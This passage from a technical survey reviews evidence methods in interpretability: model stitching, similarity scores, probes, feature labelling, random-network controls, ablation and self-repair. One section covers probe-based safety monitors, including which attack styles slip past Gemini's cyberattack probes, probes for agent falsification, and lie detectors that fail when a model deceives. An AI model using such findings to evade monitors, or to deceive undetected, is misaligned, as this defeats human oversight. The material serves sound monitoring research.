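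The experimenters chose the null controls themselves, and false maps they did not try might pass the intervention test. The test also requires both models to predict over the same vocabulary, which rules out many comparisons between models from different developers.

### What a successful stitch shows

Model stitching tests a map between two networks' representations by using it to join parts of the networks. The researcher freezes the first part of network f and the last part of network g, then trains a simple map T to connect them. The usual score is the accuracy of the combined network divided by the accuracy of g. A ratio near 1 means that the last part of g is about as accurate with activations mapped from f as with g's own activations.

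Stitching is attractive because its score measures something a network does. *Model Stitching* (2023) argues that similar representations ought to be interchangeable, and that researchers understand task accuracy much better than geometric distances. In early experiments, networks trained separately on the same task could be stitched together with little loss of performance, which suggested that all successful networks arrive at functionally similar representations.

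Stitching succeeds between too many pairs of layers. *Model Stitching* reports that a layer stitches well into every layer of the other network at an earlier relative depth. If successful stitching counts as similarity, then a late layer, where the output is almost fully computed, is similar to an early one, where little of the computation has been done.

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) stitched image classifiers to themselves and checked which layer scored as most similar to a given layer. Any score should pick the layer itself, which can be stitched perfectly by a map that changes nothing. Stitches trained for accuracy picked the correct layer 63.75% of the time in ResNet-18 and 24.17% in a small vision transformer, while CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance picked it every time. These percentages may exaggerate the fault, because when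 many stitches are close to perfect, tiny differences decide which ranks first. Stronger evidence of the fault is that layers very far apart could score as high as a layer stitched to itself.

Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to how researchers train T. If T is trained only to produce correct labels, it can learn to produce activations that g would never compute by itself but that still lead to the right label. They recommend fitting T to reproduce g's own activations, without using the labels. Within a single network, stitches fitted this way always identified the same layer. Between separately trained ResNets, their accuracy identified the corresponding layer 66% of the time, compared with 35% for stitches trained on the task. CKA identified it 96% of the time, so stitching is not better for every purpose.

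Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, worked out what a stitch measures. Usable information is the information about an answer Y that a given class of predictors, such as linear ones, can extract from a representation. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the two representations and h₂ the part of the second network that turns Z₂ into an answer. The usable information that Z₂ has about Y beyond what Z₁ offers is

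I(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = max( 0, min over stitches s of loss(h₂ ∘ s) − loss(h₂) )

If the stitched network does as well as the original, this is zero, and Z₁ contains everything about the answer that h₂ got from Z₂. A zero does not show whether stitching works in the other direction. A layer's input can always be stitched into its output, because the layer itself can serve as the stitch, but the layer may have discarded information that no reverse stitch can recover. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require a good stitch in both directions. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers, stitching often succeeded in only one direction.

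CKA is not a reliable substitute for stitching. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) tested both methods on artificial images constructed so that the first of the two networks being compared represents them like real ones, and found that the results could differ significantly.

### Information that is usable and information that is used

Almudévar and Ortega also proved a result that supports similarity scores. They call two representations of an input X representationally similar if they contain the same information about X, and functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the answer Y. When X determines Y, any information a representation contains about Y is also information about X, so representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. Functionally similar representations need not be representationally similar,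 because two networks can keep the same information about the answer while discarding different details of the input.

The result still holds when the maps are restricted, for example to linear ones, as long as each representation can be reconstructed perfectly from the other. In the experiments, the probability that a stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy approached 1 as reconstruction became perfect. Many pairs with low representational similarity also stitched well. CKA and RSA closely tracked how well one representation could be reconstructed from the other by rotation and rescaling (R² of 0.94 and 0.91), though Almudévar and Ortega checked this only in simple fully connected networks.

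The theorem is consistent with the cases in which networks had high scores but behaved differently, partly because it requires a perfect match. In the two-neuron example with a CKA of 0.9999, the first model's activations predict 99% of the variance in the second's. The unpredicted 1% includes the activity of the neuron that decides the second model's answer, so a stitch from the first model would be right only half the time. A score below 1 can't rule out such a failure unless we also know that the unpredicted variance is irrelevant to the task.

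Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar if a suitable output layer could extract the same answer from both, even if the models' actual output layers do not. The animal and rain classifiers with identical activations therefore count as functionally similar for both tasks. Sweeney's theorem concerns what output layers do with the information they receive, so the two results are compatible. A near-perfect similarity score is evidence that the same information is present in both models, which is the weakest of the claims an audit might make. It does not show whether either model uses that information.

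### When a task leaves few solutions

A more ambitious argument for similarity scores is that, if a task is hard enough, there may be so few ways to solve it that networks with similar representations must also have similar parts. Yamins and Nayebi turned this idea into theorems in *Contravariance Theory* (2026).

Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a shift converts one set of activations into the other, and strongly aligned if their individual neurons match, apart from rescaling. Suppose two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each neuron that ReLU affects puts a bend in the network's response where the neuron's value crosses zero. A linear map can stretch or tilt the response but cannot remove or create a bend, so the bends in the two networks must coincide. Each bend belongs to one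 neuron, so the neurons must match too.

The theorem puts a number on this. Let d be the number of neurons in the layer and m the smallest number whose nonlinearity any network of that architecture needs in order to solve the task. Then

share of matched neurons ≥ m / d

If a layer has 400 neurons and the task needs at least 300 of them, at least 75% of the neurons match. An easy task needs few neurons, so the guarantee is weak. That may be why Bertram and colleagues could reorganise the neurons of a digit classifier without affecting its accuracy.

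Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if two minimal networks (roughly, networks with no redundant neurons) are weakly aligned at their last layer, then they are strongly aligned at every earlier layer too, for all but a vanishingly small set of weights. They call this zippering, and they prove versions of both theorems for approximate alignment. On this view, two networks' agreement in behaviour on a hard task would already be evidence that they agree internally, and the choice of similarity score would hardly matter.

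These conditions are hard to verify in an audit. Trained networks usually have many more neurons than they need, and Braun and colleagues relied on such redundancy to draw elephants. The number m is a minimum over all possible networks of a given architecture, so auditors can't determine it by inspecting a trained model. Yamins and Nayebi leave to future work whether real networks are minimal and whether training avoids the exceptional weights.

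They note two qualifications that matter for language models. First, RSA and CKA scores change when a network contains extra copies of a neuron, so raw scores can be low even if all the neurons match. Second, in transformers, the architecture of current language models, neurons match only inside the components of each layer. The theorem does not extend to the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output, although researchers often compare models there.

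### Comparing models through their variants

A raw similarity score has no natural threshold, because nothing in it says how much two models may differ and still work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, obtain a threshold from the models themselves. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their algorithm, Congruity, checks this without needing to know what the explanation is:

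1. For each model, identify the components outside the circuit for the task. Change or remove some of them to create variants that should still work in the same way.
2. Take two variants of model A and one of model B. Score 1 if the two A variants' representations are at least as similar to each other as the first A variant's are to the B variant's, and 0 otherwise.
3. Do the same with the roles of A and B exchanged, and add the two scores.
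4. Repeat n times, call the total s, and compute Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If models A and B work in the same way, a variant of A should be as close to a variant of B as to another variant of A. In each comparison, either one is then equally likely to be closer, so s/n is about 1 and Congruity is near 1. If the models work differently, variants of the same model are always closer, so s/n is 2 and Congruity is 0.

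Sun and Toneva calibrated congruity on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand as transformers, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. It therefore distinguished networks that accuracy could not, and gave intermediate values to partly similar algorithms.

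Sun and Toneva ran a realistic test with the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which a model completes a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit for this task, while Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, against 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with the circuit studies, but every pair of models with the same circuit also came from the same developer and had a similar design and training data, which could itself make their representations alike. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to a GPT-2 model, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

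The method still doesn't make clear which Congruity values count as high. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction with its identification of parts of speech and found a Congruity of 0.48 over all words, which is higher than the average among four different sorting algorithms.

They also prove bounds that connect representations to explanations. Let D be the distance between two explanations, defined as the distance between the sets of networks that implement them, and let d be the distance between the two models' representations. In simplified form,

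(d − e) / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ d + e′ + κ₁ + κ₂

The terms e and e′ collect errors, including how far the models' outputs differ and how imperfectly the representations summarise the circuits. L measures how strongly a small change in a circuit can alter the representation. Each κ is the greatest distance between two networks that implement the same explanation. The left side means that very different representations imply different explanations if e and L are small. The right side means that similar representations imply similar explanations only if each κ is small. A broad explanation such as "the network sorts the list" allows many different implementations, so its κ is large and the upper bound is almost uninformative.

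Congruity is the best evidence so far that representations can help establish a shared mechanism, but it also depends on interventions, which are needed to create the variants by finding which components a model can do without. For the IOI task, Sun and Toneva used circuits that others had already traced. If a traced circuit omits a backup head, a variant may lack part of the mechanism it is supposed to preserve, and that error would carry over into the comparison.

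## Evidence that information can be read from a model: probes and labelled features

The claim that some information is present in a model, the weakest of the five, usually rests on a probe or a labelled feature.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on inputs whose property is already known, such as words with their parts of speech, and records the activations h at one layer. The researcher then fits a matrix A and a vector b so that the probabilities

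softmax(Ah + b)

favour the correct label as often as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed. The probe is linear because each label's score, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Its accuracy on held-out inputs shows how well a linear rule can recover the property from that layer, for inputs of that kind.

A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe to label named entities. It reached 93.5% accuracy, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1%.

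A probe may do much better than guessing because the representation already separates the labels, or because the probe learned the task from its training examples. To help distinguish these explanations, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random one of 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. These labels have no linguistic content, so a probe should be able to predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

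| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so the more flexible probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

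*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a representation may itself encode the random tags. Each word always gets the same random tag, so activations that record which word the model is reading also determine its tag. A high control score can therefore come from the representation rather than the probe. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents the check as a baseline for probe accuracy.

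### Information that a model carries but does not use

A selective probe still does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. Elazar and colleagues tested this in BERT by erasing a property and watching whether the model could still predict words. They worked on the activations just before the word-prediction layer:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Delete the directions on which the classifier relies.
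3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the remaining activations to the word-prediction layer.

As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, word prediction was about 94% accurate.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word prediction, property erased | Word prediction, random directions deleted |
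|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Erasing part of speech did far more damage than deleting random directions, so the last step of word prediction seems to depend on it. Phrase boundaries were almost as easy to read, yet erasing them cost nothing. (The first row is nearly uninformative, because the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 directions and random deletion was almost as harmful.)

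The result for phrase boundaries is narrower than often assumed. BERT may use them in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. When BERT predicted hidden words, the task it was trained for, erasing information about where phrases end did lower its score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure, but they compared only six properties.

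*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated such erasure tests on three tasks. In two of them, random deletion did more harm than the original erasure procedure. Two newer erasure methods did not have this problem.

Deleting only the one direction a probe found usually leaves the information readable, so this shortcut fails as a test of whether the model uses that information. Suppose a model stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found that, in small sequence models, a probe refitted after such a deletion recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. When Jiang instead deleted directions until no linear probe worked, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy,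 compared with under 3% for random deletions of the same size. The single-direction test had made some of these representations look unused. Before reporting that a model does not use readable information, researchers should therefore fit a new probe after the deletion to confirm that the information is gone.

A direction that detects a property perfectly may be useless for controlling it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But when they added the direction between the two groups' average activations, the model refused less often and invented more answers. A second direction, built from the model's output vocabulary, also separated the groups almost perfectly, although it was nearly at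 right angles to the first. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't identify a single direction in which the model stores the property. One direction can both detect and control a property, however. When the model chose between plain JSON and JSON inside code fences, one direction separated the two formats and, when added, removed the fences every time.

### How features get their labels

With a probe, the researcher chooses the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder produces tens of thousands of features that someone has to name afterwards. Researchers usually run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages where a feature is most active, and ask a language model what those passages have in common.

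Researchers usually score these descriptions automatically too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used a method called fuzzing, in which researchers give a language model a feature's description and passages with some words marked, and the model predicts whether the marks show where the feature was active. A high score means the description predicts when the feature is active, but it doesn't show what the feature does to the output.

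*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the source of the rotated-map experiment, measured how often a label based on activations survives a test of effects. The experimenters trained autoencoders on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They labelled each feature with the next token most enriched where the feature was active. If "Paris" is the next token at 0.1% of all positions but at 2% of the positions where a feature is active, its enrichment is 20. A feature passed if its label's enrichment exceeded 4.

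They first tried the threshold on four kinds of null feature in each of the four layers: a random direction, a feature with scrambled coordinates, a noisy copy of a real feature, and a feature that almost never fires. All 16 failed to meet it, as they should. But these nulls were easy to reject, since even the noisy copies kept little of the original enrichment.

The experimenters then took the 150 most enriched features from each layer and ablated them on text that had played no part in the labelling. For a feature with label C, they measured how much the model's prediction loss rose where C was the next token (ΔL_C) and elsewhere (ΔL_¬C):

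S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_¬C) / standard error of the difference

The experimenters counted the label as supported if S exceeded 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. For each feature, they ran the same test on C with three matched controls from the same layer that had similar activity but different labels. After they excluded features whose label was too rare in the test text or that had no suitable control, 405 of the 600 remained.

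Ablation supported 45% of the enriched features and 0.5% of the matched controls. The difference has a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 58 percentage points. The share of enriched features supported ranged from 24% in layer 4 of Pythia-160M to 58% in layer 16 of Pythia-410M.

The comparison with controls is good evidence that enrichment is informative. If any active feature affected any common token, the controls would have passed about as often. But over half of the labels had no support from ablation, even though these were the most enriched features and the labels were single tokens. A label such as "deception" is much harder to test, and this experiment gives no reason to expect that such labels would pass more often.

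Some of the unsupported labels may still be right, because the ablation test can miss real effects. To estimate how often this happens, the experimenters used calculus to choose directions that should affect the prediction of C, then ablated them. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions. It supported 40% of the enriched features in that model, so if it misses real features at the same rate, the true share is about 0.40 / 0.90, or 44%. The true share may be higher, because a typical feature probably has a weaker effect than the chosen directions and is therefore easier to miss. In Pythia-410M, ablating the chosen directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown.

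The experimenters also tried the opposite intervention, activating a feature where it is normally inactive. This supported the labels of 65% of the features, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. A failed ablation is therefore weak evidence that a label is wrong, and the 45% figure depends on the choice of intervention.

### Findings on networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the thousands of comparisons involved. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove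 an output) have all produced plausible findings from randomly initialised networks.

Correcting for multiple comparisons does not remove the harder cases, where the effect is real but training did not produce it. The paper proposes comparing the trained network with random ones:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record the result T, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Randomise the weights, apply the whole method again and record the result. Do this B times.
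3. Compute p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. The experiments in the paper used 100.

Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish BERT from its randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. A layer can fail this test and still contain the information, because a word's part of speech depends largely on which word it is, and random layers scramble the input without erasing it.

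A third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and a probe on the last random layer explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, so the trained layers had added some readable location information, but much of the location information was already in the embeddings.

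Labelled features have the same problem. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on randomised copies of them. In many settings, features from the trained and randomised models got similar fuzzing scores, particularly in the larger models. When they replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence, the scores fell to about chance. The scores therefore depended on consistent structure in the text, and random layers preserve enough of that structure for features to be easy to describe. The scores did not capture that features in the trained models' later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens than features from the randomised models, which mostly responded to one or a few.

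Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made parts of the autoencoder random. Some autoencoders had random feature directions that training could change only slightly or not at all, and others had a random rule for when each feature fires. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also worked as well for editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72), so an evaluation that includes an intervention can still miss a poor set of features. On artificial data with 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied as in real text, three of the four kinds of autoencoder tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

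The right control depends on the claim. Comparison with a randomised language model tests whether training produced the finding, while comparison with a partly random autoencoder tests whether the score depends on learning good features. If the claim is only that information can be read from the activations, an equally good result from a random network does not count against it.

### When readability is enough

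A monitor that flags dangerous requests relies on this kind of modest claim. It has to flag dangerous requests and leave others alone, and its users can measure how well it does both on new data. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model itself uses the signal that the monitor reads.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) evaluated probes this way in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team set the alarm threshold on one collection of prompts and measured errors on other, deliberately different collections. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, asked to classify the prompts.

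| Test prompts | Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Miss | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Miss | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
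| Attacks disguised by another AI | Miss | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The linear probe looks usable on short prompts but is useless on long ones, because it averages its score over all tokens and a short attack barely affects the score among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. These findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini, although the selected probe still missed over 40% of the disguised attacks. Developing and testing these probes did not require a claim about how Gemini processes such requests.

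*AgentDecept* (2026) shows even more clearly that a probe can detect a behaviour without reading the mechanism that produced it. It used probes to detect falsification in transcripts of Gemini agents, but the probes read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed those transcripts. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, which means that a randomly chosen positive example scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one 97.9% of the time.

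That number is less useful to an auditor than it looks, because the probe's detection rate depends heavily on the threshold. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. An evaluation of a detector must therefore report the error rates at the threshold in use.

A claim that a probe works also has to specify the version of the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 1% and then updated the underlying models without changing the probes. In the worst case, the rate rose to 15.12%. AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058 in their main tests, because it depends only on the order of the scores. An update that raises every score equally keeps the order but pushes harmless prompts over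 the threshold. Recalculating the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target.

Good error rates show that a detector predicts well, but they are not evidence of mechanism. For monitors of AI agents, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats better prediction from activations as predictive value, not as evidence of a causal state. A developer who wants to make a model safe by deleting the detected direction needs evidence from interventions.

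Error rates are also informative only if the test data resemble the cases that matter, which is a serious problem for lie detectors. If a model answers honestly throughout the training data, "this answer is true" and "the model will give this answer" are the same label, so accuracy cannot show which one the probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this perfect aliasing. In its experiments, probes trained only on contexts where the model complied had an AUROC near zero at the final layer when the model deceived, meaning they ranked almost every pair of true and false answers in the wrong order. Probes trained on both kinds of context reached 1.000. Training them required labelled examples of deception, which an auditor will not have for a form of deception that nobody has yet observed.

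## Evidence of necessity and sufficiency: ablation, patching and transfer

Probes and feature labels describe activations without changing them. To find out whether a component is necessary, researchers have to replace the component's output and measure how the model's output changes. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, they usually measure the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one.

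### What to put in a component's place

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different input.

Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit with mean ablation, replacing a head's output with its average over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names. This keeps what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes what varies, such as which name it is. They avoided zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on a head's average output as if it were a constant, so removing it can harm performance for reasons unrelated to names.

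The choice of ablation method can decide which components belong to a circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) demonstrated this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection in the network carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy and changes nothing, while zero ablation deletes it and breaks the program. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods that used or approximated resample ablation, but graded them against the circuit required under zero ablation, and all three fell short. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on single connections and graded all three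 against the resample circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

Zero ablation can also do more than remove a signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 4 for a matching false one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place any substituted value v on one scale:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the two activations (5), and Δ is the activation for the other statement minus the activation for the current one (4 − 6 = −2). For the true statement, leaving the activation at 6 gives λ = 1, and substituting 4 gives λ = −1. The midpoint gives λ = 0, which carries no information about truth. Zero ablation gives λ = 2 × 5 / −2 = −5, far beyond −1, the usual value for a false statement. Mean ablation gives λ near 0 on average if the reference set is balanced, but λ can be far from 0 for pairs whose activations differ only slightly. In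 all three kinds of ablation, the data determine λ, and the experimenter usually doesn't know its value.

### Random controls and unrelated behaviours

Removing enough of a network will damage almost any behaviour, so an ablation result needs a comparison. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2*, part of an online grading scheme for interpretability claims, calls for researchers to name the ablation method, give the effect with a confidence interval, and report the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen components.

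Removing the same number of components can disturb a model by different amounts, because some components produce much larger outputs than others. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, therefore used controls that change the activations by the same amount and at the same position as the ablation, but in a way unrelated to what the block had computed.

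A random control does not show whether the ablation also harms other behaviours. To test this, Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, measured how much each ablation lowered the log-probability of the right answer on several kinds of task, and defined

selectivity = damage to the target task − greatest damage to any other task

In Mistral-7B, removing the five heads selected for arithmetic reduced performance by 0.951 on arithmetic and 0.953 on another task, so their selectivity was −0.002. If Quirke had tested only arithmetic, this result would have looked strong. Removing the five arithmetic heads in Llama-3-8B reduced arithmetic performance by only 0.166, but it reduced performance on every other task by at most 0.005, which makes it better evidence that the heads serve arithmetic in particular.

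Selectivity can also depend on the measure. When Quirke ablated the arithmetic heads in Qwen2.5-7B, the score based on log-probabilities fell by 0.364 on arithmetic and by at most 0.051 on other tasks. But accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10 points on other tasks.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three heads that copy the right name to the output, eight backup heads compensated so well that the logit difference fell by only 5%. The researchers suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused this. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

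*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the takeover in GPT-2 small in more detail. Removing the three name-copying heads reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the backup heads' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each separately. Removing the name-copying heads while holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which confirms that the change in the backups was compensating for the loss.

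To measure self-repair in general, researchers compare two effects. A component's direct effect (DE) is what its own output adds to the score of a token. Its total effect is the change in that score when they ablate the component and let all later components respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

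McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts. Later layers compensated most when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, restoring about 70% of the lost score. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families and found this self-repair in many later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect, so that the model did better without the head. Because of this variation, no single correction factor can convert an ablation effect into a component's true importance.

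Some self-repair comes from components that contribute more after the ablation, as the IOI backups do, and some comes from components that stop counteracting the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3.

A third source involves no other component at all. Before computing its output, a language model divides the activations by a scaling factor S that is proportional to their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the new factor S′ is smaller too, and the division magnifies everything that remains:

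Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the correct token's score was 20, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 20 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.11. The 2% change in scale offsets almost four fifths of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scaling factor shrank on 91% of the tested tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation.

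Rescaling does not explain the IOI backups. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling factors fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects. They also removed sets of three heads that matched the name-copying heads in depth, damage to the task and change to the output. This did not reveal the backups, so the response depends on which heads are missing. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* also found that compensation depends on a block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

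### Whether backups are dormant

Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on when something breaks. They changed the value of one or two important neurons gradually and measured how much later components contributed to a model's true-or-false verdicts. If a backup only switches on after damage, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Most contributions followed a straight line instead:

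E(λ) = own + γλ

λ is the scale defined above, and own is what the component contributes when λ is 0. Of the 81 components tested in four models, 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of them, meaning that they contributed more as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between (R² of 0.65 to 0.91). In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes. On this account, apparent self-repair comes from a dependence already present in the intact model.

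The evidence is good for the true-or-false task, but Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so other components may behave differently. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports more mixed results. As the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one, backup heads contributed more and opposition from other heads fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads did not reproduce the backup heads' response, so that response must partly depend on indirect routes.

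Finding no effect from ablating a component does not show that the component is unused. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfect backup and a component that does nothing can have the same activations and the same lack of effect in the intact model, and differ only once the component that the backup would replace is removed.

Conditional co-ablation ablates every candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of components. It ranks the candidates by how much their effect grows. For the IOI backups, its AUROC was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. However, the analyst must already know which set to remove. The ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of head, but only weakly (average rank correlation 0.12).

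Rushing and Nanda consider self-repair less of a problem for finding the main parts of a circuit, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out. This reasoning does not support claims that a component plays no part.

### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupt prompt, which changes a crucial detail. For the IOI task, the corrupt prompt might replace the names so that none is repeated.

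Copying an activation from the corrupt run into the clean run tests necessity. If the logit difference falls, the clean run depended on information at that site. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupt run tests sufficiency. If the logit difference recovers, that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, given everything else in the corrupt run. Researchers need both directions because corrupting one component at a time misses pairs in which either component is enough (OR), and restoring one at a time misses pairs in which both are needed (AND).

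Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe the usual score as the measured behaviour after patching minus its value in the corrupt run. Dividing by the gap between the two unpatched runs puts it on a common scale:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

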